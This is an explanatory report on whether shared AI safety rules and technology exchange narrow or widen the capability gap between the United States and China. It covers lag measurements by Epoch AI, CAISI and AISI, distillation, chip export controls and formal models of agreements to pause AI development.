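# Do shared AI safety rules and technology exchange narrow or widen the gap between leading AI powers?

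## The question, the two arguments and the forms a rule can take

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A day later President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

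Both statements bear on whether the gap between a leading AI power and its closest rival shrinks or grows when they accept common safety rules or teach each other how to make AI safe. The United States leads in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and China follows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. A safety rule here is a limit or duty on developing or deploying AI that two or more powers accept, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a duty to test a model before release. Technology exchange is the deliberate transfer of knowledge, tools or equipment from one power to another. A treaty can contain rules without any exchange, and two governments can swap testing methods without agreeing to any rules, so a claim about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

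### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The capability gap is the difference between what the best AI systems of two powers can do on the same date. A common measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests into one score. Most public discussion uses months instead. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving.

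Lag and catch-up time can differ considerably. The lag is roughly the gap divided by the leader's past speed, while the catch-up time is roughly the gap divided by the follower's future speed. The independent commentator scaling01 (2026) calls them the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about 4.4 to 5.3 months and a forward-looking gap of about 8.6 to 11 months. The forward-looking estimate counts from April 2026, when the leading American model came out. Counted from Kimi K3's release, the same forecasts put catch-up roughly five to eight months away.

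If the leader improves at a steady speed, the gap in points equals that speed multiplied by the follower's lag. A follower six months behind a leader that gains 16 points a year is 8 points behind. When the leader's speed changes, the gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. If the leader's speed doubles to 32 points a year while the follower cuts its lag to four months, the gap widens from 8 points to almost 11.

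Tests of hacking skill offer a real but loose example of a lag that shortens while the capability gap grows. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months more recently. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI also cut its estimate of how long the frontier takes to double the length of the cyber tasks it can complete, from eight months to 4.7. Taking the midpoints, the lag fell from eight months to five and a half, but the gap grew slightly, from one doubling at the old pace to about 1.2 at the new one. However, the 4.7-month figure covers the whole period since late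 2024, so AISI was at least partly correcting its earlier estimate rather than recording a change of pace. If the doubling time was 4.7 months all along, the gap shrank with the lag, from 1.7 doublings to 1.2.

The size of a gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI studies the length of task that a model can complete, it takes the logarithm of that length, because progress is then roughly linear. On that scale, a leader at two hours and a follower at one hour are as far apart as a leader at twenty hours and a follower at ten, although the gap in hours is ten times larger in the second case. A lag in months is the same on either scale, since it depends only on when the leader passed a given mark. This makes the lag more reliable for comparing dates, but it doesn't show how much ability improves in a month.

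### The catch-up argument

Some people fear that cooperation would help the follower narrow the gap, and they make two arguments. The first is that a limit on dangerous abilities or on very large training runs affects only developers that have reached it, and the leader reaches it first. While the leader tests, waits or stops, the follower is still below the limit and works at full speed. The second is that governments that want safe AI on both sides have to discuss how to test models, what has gone wrong and which safeguards work, and whoever knows more has more to give away. If part of that knowledge also helps to build stronger systems, the follower advances faster than it would have alone.

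Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argued that the Chinese government sees safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the one official dialogue held under Biden, in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, but China sent diplomats, who complained about American export controls on AI chips.

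That episode supports a narrower claim than the one McGuire draws from it. It suggests that Beijing wanted chips and used the meeting to ask for them. It does not show that safety talks leak useful knowledge, and diplomats are poorly placed to carry technical knowledge home. Bargaining is therefore a third path to a narrower gap, in which the leader loosens its controls on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) in return for promises about safety. McGuire wants export controls kept off the agenda for that reason, as does Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who is far friendlier to talks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, advises American negotiators to walk away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips.

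Trump's objection is more general. He said in late September that working with Xi Jinping on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese counterparts, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Scholars of international relations would call this a concern with relative gains, meaning what one party gains compared with its rival. If an exchange lifts the leader by 1 point and the follower by 3, both have better systems, but the leader's advantage shrinks by 2 points. A leading government that cares only about its own systems would accept that exchange, while one that cares mainly about its lead would refuse it.

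The effect of an exchange depends on what is shared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan concedes that in some areas, knowing how to test for a new ability is close to knowing how to build it. He suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. These figures are invented for illustration, and nobody can directly measure such percentages.

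The effect of a transfer also depends on whether it lifts the follower once or makes it permanently faster. Suppose again that the leader is 8 points ahead and both sides gain 16 points a year. A one-time transfer worth 2 points cuts the gap to 6 points and the lag to four and a half months, and both then stay the same. Knowledge that raises the follower's speed by 2 points a year closes the whole gap in four years. The catch-up argument is therefore much stronger for research methods and engineering skill, which keep adding to the follower's progress, than for a list of dangerous prompts or a report on last month's accident.

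The effect of an exchange also depends on diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower with or without the leader's consent. McGuire himself lists smuggled chips and distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, among the ways Chinese firms already draw on American work. An exchange narrows the gap only by giving the follower knowledge it would otherwise have obtained later or not at all. Knowledge can also flow towards the leader. Sheehan points out that China has four years of practice in registering and testing models under detailed regulations, and he thinks American officials could learn from parts of it.

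### The cheating argument

The catch-up argument assumes that the parties keep the rule. A different worry is that one of them will break it. Compliance depends on verification, the means by which each party checks that the other keeps an agreement, and software in a data centre is harder to count than missiles in a silo. A party that expects to escape detection can therefore carry on in secret while its rival complies. A secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back is called a breakout. An outsider, meaning a state or developer that the agreement does not bind, can advance openly.

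McGuire also argues that any agreement with China on AI safety would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026, in the interview quoted by KSL, that a moratorium or heavy regulation would lose the race to China. Johnson was speaking of American law, which does not bind Chinese developers, so his point applies to restraint by one side and is not an argument against an agreement that restrains both.

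If one side breaks the rule, the effect on the gap depends on which side it is. Cheating by the follower narrows the gap and may reverse it, while cheating by the leader widens it, because the follower is still holding back. American writers mostly picture a Chinese violation, but the leader could cheat too. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so a leader that broke the rule could start with systems that outsiders have never seen.

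The catch-up and cheating arguments start from contrary assumptions, but an opponent of agreements can use both if the follower is the one that would cheat. The gap then narrows whether the rule holds or fails. If the leader is more likely to cheat, the two arguments lead to different conclusions about the gap.

McGuire treats the gap as a cause as well as an effect, because he thinks its width determines whether an agreement can hold. He thinks tighter export controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then want limits on American systems, and it would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American models would detect a violation and Washington would punish it. However, what McGuire reports about Chinese military thinking reveals a weakness in the proposal.

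### The possibility of lock-in

McGuire writes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions to the United States for weakening the Soviet Union. On that view, a common rule fixes the ranking on the day it is signed, because the follower promises not to build what the leader has already built and gets to keep. The rule neither helps the follower catch up nor encourages anyone to cheat.

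The fear makes sense for a power that expects to catch up, because it would lose the most from a freeze. McGuire told a panel discussion that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. The fear also makes McGuire's strategy less certain than he presents it. Officials who already see arms control as a device of the strong may trust a rule less when the strong party is two years ahead and has tightened its export controls to get there.

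Whichever side asks for talks attracts this kind of suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in an AI summit to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Their comments are weak evidence of Washington's actual motive, but some people on each side do believe that the other wants rules in order to win.

### Four forms of rule

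Much of the disagreement comes from people having different rules in mind, as a simple example can show. Suppose a leader is at 100 points, a follower is at 92, and both gain 16 points a year. The follower is then six months behind. The numbers are only illustrative, though 16 points a year is close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

| Rule | Leader and follower after 12 months | Leader and follower after 24 months |
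|---|---|---|
| No rule | 116 and 108 (leader ahead by 8) | 132 and 124 (leader ahead by 8) |
| Common ceiling at 110 | 110 and 108 (leader ahead by 2) | 110 and 110 (level) |
| Ceiling, follower ignores it | 110 and 108 (leader ahead by 2) | 110 and 124 (follower ahead by 14) |
| Ceiling, leader ignores it | 116 and 108 (leader ahead by 8) | 132 and 110 (leader ahead by 22) |
| Both halve their speed | 108 and 100 (leader ahead by 8) | 116 and 108 (leader ahead by 8) |
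| Only the leader halves its speed | 108 and 108 (level) | 116 and 124 (follower ahead by 8) |
| Fixed ratio of 92 to 100 | 116 and 106.7 (leader ahead by 9.3) | 132 and 121.4 (leader ahead by 10.6) |

Under a common ceiling of 110, the leader reaches the limit after 7.5 months and has to stop. The follower reaches it after 13.5 months, which closes the gap. This is the simplest form of the catch-up argument, and it holds even if the two sides exchange no technology and both act in good faith. The height of the ceiling affects only when the follower catches up. With a ceiling of 140, the gap would stay at 8 points for two and a half years before it began to close.

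The ceiling also makes the three measures give different results. At month 12 the follower stands at 108, only 2 points behind, and needs another month and a half to draw level. The leader passed 108 in month 6, so the calendar lag is still six months. The lag stays at six months until the follower reaches the ceiling, then drops immediately to zero. Anyone tracking only the lag would therefore see no effect of the rule until the follower had caught up.

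If the follower ignores the ceiling, it takes the lead after month 13.5, and by month 19.5 it is 8 points ahead, as far as it was originally behind. If the leader ignores the ceiling instead, the follower stops at 110 and the leader keeps pulling away. An outsider that starts at 84 points, a year behind the leader, passes both compliant parties after 19.5 months. Verification therefore matters at different times for different parties, because a follower gains no lead from breaking the rule until it passes the ceiling, whereas a leader can break the rule from the first day it applies.

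If both sides instead slow down together, each halving its speed, the gap stays at 8 points and the lag gradually doubles to 12 months over the first year. An American official measuring the lead in months could report that it had doubled, while a Chinese official measuring it in points could report that it had not changed, and both would be right. In the extreme case, a freeze, the follower stays 8 points behind and the lag grows by a month for every month the freeze lasts. This is the lock-in that the Chinese strategists describe.

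If only the leader halves its speed, the gap closes in 12 months and the follower then leads, even if nobody cheats. Johnson had this case in mind. It can also arise under a common rule, if the rule restricts what the leader does and hardly affects the follower.

The remaining form is a fixed ratio, under which the parties agree to keep some quantity in proportion. If they held their scores at 92 to 100, the gap would grow from 8 points to 9.3 after a year. But a ratio of scores has no firm meaning, because the zero of such an index is arbitrary. Subtracting 80 from every score would put the same two powers at 12 and 20, a ratio of 60 to 100, and holding them to that ratio for a year would widen the gap to 14.4. A workable ratio would have to govern something inspectors can count, and compute is the obvious candidate. If every doubling of compute added the same number of points, a fixed ratio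 of compute would contribute a constant number of points to the gap, however large both sides grew.

How a ratio rule affects the gap depends on the ratio chosen. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. A ratio near that figure would write the American advantage into a treaty, while a ratio of one to one would let China catch up by agreement. Negotiators would have to bargain over any figure in between, and unlike with a ceiling, they would have to state the ranking of the two powers in numbers.

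The calculation treats the two speeds as independent, although a follower that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. It also covers only rules that limit development, while some agreements limit use instead. In November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and that this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding. A rule like this doesn't limit what laboratories can build, so it has no direct effect on the gap, whether or not the countries follow it.

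### The gap and the danger

Whether a rule narrows the gap is a separate question from whether it makes AI less dangerous. McGuire links the two closely because he thinks much of the danger comes from China catching up, which would make it better able to put the United States at risk. Sheehan cares more about accidents that spill across borders, and he wants both countries to get better at building AI safely, whoever is ahead.

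The example of the hypothetical powers shows that a rule's effect on the gap can differ greatly from its effect on the strongest system. A common ceiling and a slowdown by the leader alone both close the gap in little more than a year, but after two years the strongest system stands at 110 under the ceiling and 124 under the leader's slowdown. A shared slowdown leaves the gap at 8 points, the same as with no rule, while the strongest system stands at 116 instead of 132. If danger rises with the ability of the strongest system, the shared slowdown reduces danger without changing the gap.

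## How wide the gap is and how capability spreads without an agreement

Most 2026 measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. No agreement limited what either country's laboratories could build in that time, and American papers, chips and open models all reached Chinese developers. Any effect of a future agreement would be in addition to that flow.

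### How evaluators measure the gap

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months comes from a daily comparison of the best Chinese and American models. For each day, Epoch AI measures how long ago the best American model was last at the level of the best Chinese model so far, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it falls. It has ranged from 4 months to 14, reaching 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. When the data end, in December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145, but the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max alone ran from 140 to 153.

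The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, using a method from school testing. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high.

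DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI's figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. CAISI's tests as a whole could still favour American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and disputes its claim that the gap is widening. The article cites an index by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

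Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag for a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The table pairs each Chinese model with an American model that performed about as well.

| Evaluator and type of test | Chinese model | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
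| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |

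The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may come from the tests rather than from the models. The two Chinese models performed almost identically on most of the tests they shared. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the two were within about two points of each other in science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 did better on a set of hacking puzzles, with 39 percent against an estimated 32. The July assessment also had no abstract reasoning test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on CAISI's spring test of that skill.

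The British results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. Its 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program. Its longer tests simulate an attack on a whole company network. GLM-5.2 trailed further on the longer tests, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

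Every American model in the table came out before March 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The lag behind a jump like that can't be measured in months until a Chinese model matches it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell short in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the leading American models at 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, the best American models gained full control over what code the target ran in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

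Kimi K3 looked much stronger on other measures. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building what users see on a website) in rankings by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, scaling01 counted Kimi K3's wins as 30 over Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but only 12 over the newer Claude Fable 5. A model can plausibly be level with the frontier at web design and well behind it at breaking into networks, so a single figure for the gap averages over large differences between skills.

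Some sources give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk from 8 percent to 1.7 percent on some benchmarks. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months. In April 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, about 5 percent below the American GPT-5.5 Pro's 159.4, but an American model had passed 151.6 five months earlier.

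### Why the lag of open models is a different quantity

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In an earlier version, the estimate was three months and 7 points. The four-month figure does not show that China has nearly halved its seven-month lag behind the United States, because the seven months are an average over three years, including the long lag of early 2024, while the four months cover only the first part of 2026.

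The two estimates also compare different groups of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open American model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is a closed Chinese one, available only through Alibaba's own service. Epoch AI finds that the two lags are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed. Companies' release decisions could quickly end that similarity. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the lag of open models would disappear without any improvement in China's best model. The lag of open models would grow if DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing their weights, even if China fell no further behind.

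Even within one estimate, points and months don't convert consistently. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier, a gap of 8 points corresponds to almost seven months rather than four. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because capability jumps when new models are released. A follower that falls just short of the leader's latest model counts as trailing only since that model's release, although on a smooth trend the leader would have passed the follower's level earlier.

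### McGuire's eight months and 2 percent

McGuire and CAISI each reported, at around the same time, that China was eight months behind. Epoch AI's separate index gives some independent support, with an average gap of seven months. But eight months is at the long end of the 2026 measurements, and it is a better estimate of the gap in overall ability than of the gap in hacking.

McGuire's other figure, that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, is harder to check because it concerns what China makes, while Chinese laboratories also use imported and rented chips. The computing used to train individual models allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about 6 percent of GPT-5's total and less than 1 percent of Grok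 4's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 23 percent of GPT-5's total. Epoch AI labels all these estimates except DeepSeek's as speculative. They are consistent with a large American advantage in compute, but they cannot confirm the 2 percent figure, because a country's total also includes the chips used to run models for users and to conduct research experiments.

The same estimates suggest that developers can reach nearly the same ability a little later with much less compute. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scored 147.4 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed in December with 146.5, and its training took less than a hundredth as many operations. Better methods, borrowed knowledge and differences in how the companies spent their compute could all have contributed, but the scores alone don't show how much each did.

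### Open weights and publications

The cheapest way to acquire another country's AI is to download an open-weight model or try a published method, neither of which requires the original developer's help. Jin and colleagues studied this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, by counting forks, the copies developers make of a project to use or change it. They found that Chinese developers copied American open models extensively, and that American developers adopted Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

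By 2026 the leading Chinese models were open and the leading American ones were closed, so finished models near the frontier mostly spread from China to the United States. The Decoder reported that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. American patents hardly mention them, but Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use the models and leave them out of legal documents.

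This traffic may affect the gap at the frontier less than its volume suggests. A Chinese model that is months behind adds little to the best American system, though its developers' published methods might add more. Jin and colleagues also compared 189 official open models with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from them. Within each size class, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as the models got larger. Volunteers can therefore spread capability widely without improving a country's best model much.

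### Distillation

Distillation works even on a closed model, because a developer can train a weaker model on the closed model's answers to a large number of questions without seeing its weights. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of what that skill cost to develop. An American company can refuse suspicious customers or limit what its model reveals, but as long as it sells access to the public, it cannot keep every answer from a rival.

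American accusations of distillation are easier to find than measurements of it. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder said the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 were consistent with that accusation.

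That reading is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI block many hacking requests in the versions they sell, so a rival who copied those versions would see few good answers about hacking. However, GLM-5.2 faces a similar accusation and is stronger at hacking than overall. CAISI placed it level with a February 2026 model at hacking but only with a December 2025 model overall. Either Z.ai obtained its hacking ability some other way or the pattern is a poor test for distillation. Kimi K3's results could also mean that its developer spent little effort on hacking.

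Even proof that Moonshot distilled American models would not show how much distillation helped. Measuring how many months it saved would require building a second Kimi K3 with the same people and chips but without the American models' outputs. Distillation also depends on access, so if American laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves for longer, rivals can copy only older ones.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

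The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it added further rules in 2023 and 2024. Unlike model weights, chips cannot be copied for free, and their supply limits how much training a developer can do. The controls never cut off that supply completely. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules.

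McGuire lists four ways Chinese companies can get around the controls: buying some American chips legally, smuggling others through third countries, renting chips over the internet, and using American chipmaking equipment to produce their own. Renting is especially hard for export law to cover, because the chips can stay in a data centre outside China while the customer sends in data and receives a trained model. McGuire regards these gaps as policy choices that Washington could reverse, but he does not estimate how much compute each provides. Even a careful count would rely partly on guesses, because smugglers hide their shipments and cloud companies rarely publish their customers' usage.

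Legal chip sales are the clearest case of technology exchange without a safety rule. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far more powerful chip than China could previously buy legally, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government receiving a quarter of the proceeds. The announced terms did not require buyers to test their models or limit what they built.

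The effect on compute depends on how many chips arrive. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for typical training work. A hypothetical delivery of 10,000 H200s, running for 90 days at an assumed 40 percent of that speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3.2 and almost half its estimate for GPT-5. A delivery of that size would be enough to change what a Chinese laboratory could attempt.

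Chip sales would affect the gap less than they would affect compute. A buyer might have rented or smuggled some of those chips anyway. Sales could also take business from Chinese chipmakers, since Jin and colleagues cite earlier research linking American restrictions to greater self-reliance in China. In that case, a sale would strengthen Chinese AI laboratories now but weaken the country's chip industry later. McGuire gives more weight to the immediate gain and wants the route closed.

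### The movement of researchers

Some know-how can't be fully written down and spreads only through people who work together. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. For example, an engineer who has rescued a failing training run knows which warning signs matter and takes that knowledge to a new employer. Engineers move in both directions, so their moves could narrow or widen the gap overall.

A count of departures would not measure this channel well, because one experienced engineer might contribute more to a laboratory than fifty recent graduates. There is also reason to doubt that a shortage of skill holds China back. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that progress in AI requires both skilled people and large amounts of computing, and that China has more than enough skilled people. If they are right, another shipment of chips would help China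 more than another returning researcher.

### Have export controls made China more efficient?

Lifting the controls in exchange for safety promises would narrow the gap if the controls slow China, but would matter less if they have instead pushed Chinese developers towards better methods. The study by Jin and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to trace the Chinese response, and covers four American policies: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

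Jin and colleagues counted weekly forks of projects related to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from five weeks before each event to five weeks after. They compared these with forks of other software, and compared Chinese with American activity. This design should remove the effects of general growth in programming and of changes that affected both countries equally. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series, about twelve times the rise of 0.012 in the American one. The two series diverged most around the chip controls.

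The study has no direct record of where each developer lived, so it assigns forks to countries by time of day. Forks made between midnight and the end of the 17th hour count as Chinese, and later ones count as American. GitHub's public records use universal time, and on that clock the Chinese series would include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Some of the apparent Chinese response may therefore have come from elsewhere.

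Other events also fell inside the window, including DeepSeek's release of V3 three weeks after the December 2024 controls. Chinese programmers might have rushed to copy V3 even without the controls. A fork shows interest in a project, but it is weak evidence of how capable the next model will be.

The study also counts papers on six ways of saving compute, such as compressing models or using less memory. After the October 2022 controls, the number of Chinese papers on these subjects grew relative to the American number. This could reflect the rapid growth of Chinese AI research in general as well as a new interest in efficiency, because the comparison uses counts of papers rather than their share of each country's output. Jin and colleagues report associations and do not claim that the controls caused the change.

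Brundage and Werner accept that the controls made Chinese researchers more efficient, and give DeepSeek's R1 as an example, but they still think the controls slowed China's catching up on balance. A laboratory that learns to do more with each chip may still do less in total than it would have done with plenty of them. Published efficiency methods also help the leader. An American company that reads a Chinese paper on more efficient training can apply its methods to a much larger stock of chips, so Chinese efficiency need not narrow the gap.

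Brundage and Werner expect the slowdown to be temporary. Each tenfold increase in compute brings much less than a tenfold improvement, which limits how far the leader can pull ahead by building more data centres. They also think China could build an extremely large data centre much faster than the United States if its leaders came to see AI as a threat to their rule. McGuire is more confident in the controls and believes tighter ones could more than double the American lead. Neither side calculates how many months the controls have added to that lead so far.

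### The share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion

Such a calculation would require knowing how AI in China would have developed since 2022 without export controls, or with a safety agreement in place, and neither situation occurred. The measurements show how far behind China is, but a country could lag by the same amount whether it copied almost everything or nothing.

A steady gap can result from the follower's own work or from diffusion, as a simple model shows. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower keeps pace 8 points behind, roughly as in Epoch AI's data. Let the follower's yearly gain be a + bG, where a is the progress it would make alone, G is the gap, and b is the extra yearly progress it gets from diffusion for each point of the gap. The gap stays steady when a + 8b = 14. A follower with a = 14 and b = 0 keeps pace entirely through its own work, while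 one with a = 0 and b = 1.75 does so entirely through diffusion. Their records so far would look the same, but they would respond very differently to a change in the leader's speed.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed, after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follower draws level after 6.9 months | Follower ahead by 6 points |
| Half | Follower draws level after 9.5 months | Leader ahead by 1.4 points |
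| All | Follower still 1.4 points behind after 12 months | Leader ahead by 4.1 points |

The catch-up argument is strongest in the first row, where the follower needs nothing from the leader and a leader that pauses gives away its advantage. It is weaker in the last row, where the follower slows down with the leader. Knowledge exchange has the reverse pattern, because a follower in the last row already learns most of what it needs through other channels.

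Researchers could separate the effects of these channels only if one closed while the others stayed open. That is unlikely to happen in late 2026, because Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation at the same time. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). If the lag does grow, the measurements alone will not show whether the export controls or the crackdown caused it.

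## Models of agreements to slow or pause development

No two powers have yet slowed frontier AI under an agreement, so some of the evidence on how one would affect the gap has to come from formal models. These models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not what Washington or Beijing will do, and their numbers are only as reliable as the inputs the modelers chose.

Two models from late 2026 give very different results for the gap. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe a form of restraint in which a leader that slows down for safety ends up level with its rival. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a joint pause preserves the gap but steadily shortens the time the follower would need to close it in secret.

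### A race against rising safety

Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, of MIT and Columbia University, model two developers who each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Full speed adds one unit of capability per unit of time. Safety research and institutions improve at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do, and this steadily raises a safety threshold X. There is no danger while the stronger developer's capability is at or below X. Once it exceeds X by a distance D, disaster can strike at a rate of λ₀ + φ(D), where φ never falls as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

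Until then, a developer with capability Aᵢ earns profits at a rate of e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both earn more when both advance equally. The two developers have the same top speed and neither learns from the other, so any gap between them would stay the same size if both raced.

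Restraint lasts only if the danger outweighs the profit growth that the developers give up. A developer that drops from full speed to speed g loses 1 − g units of progress a month. If it slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both slow down, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slowdown gives back (1 − g)β. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. An outcome is stable here if neither developer gains by departing from it alone.

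| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two boundaries | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

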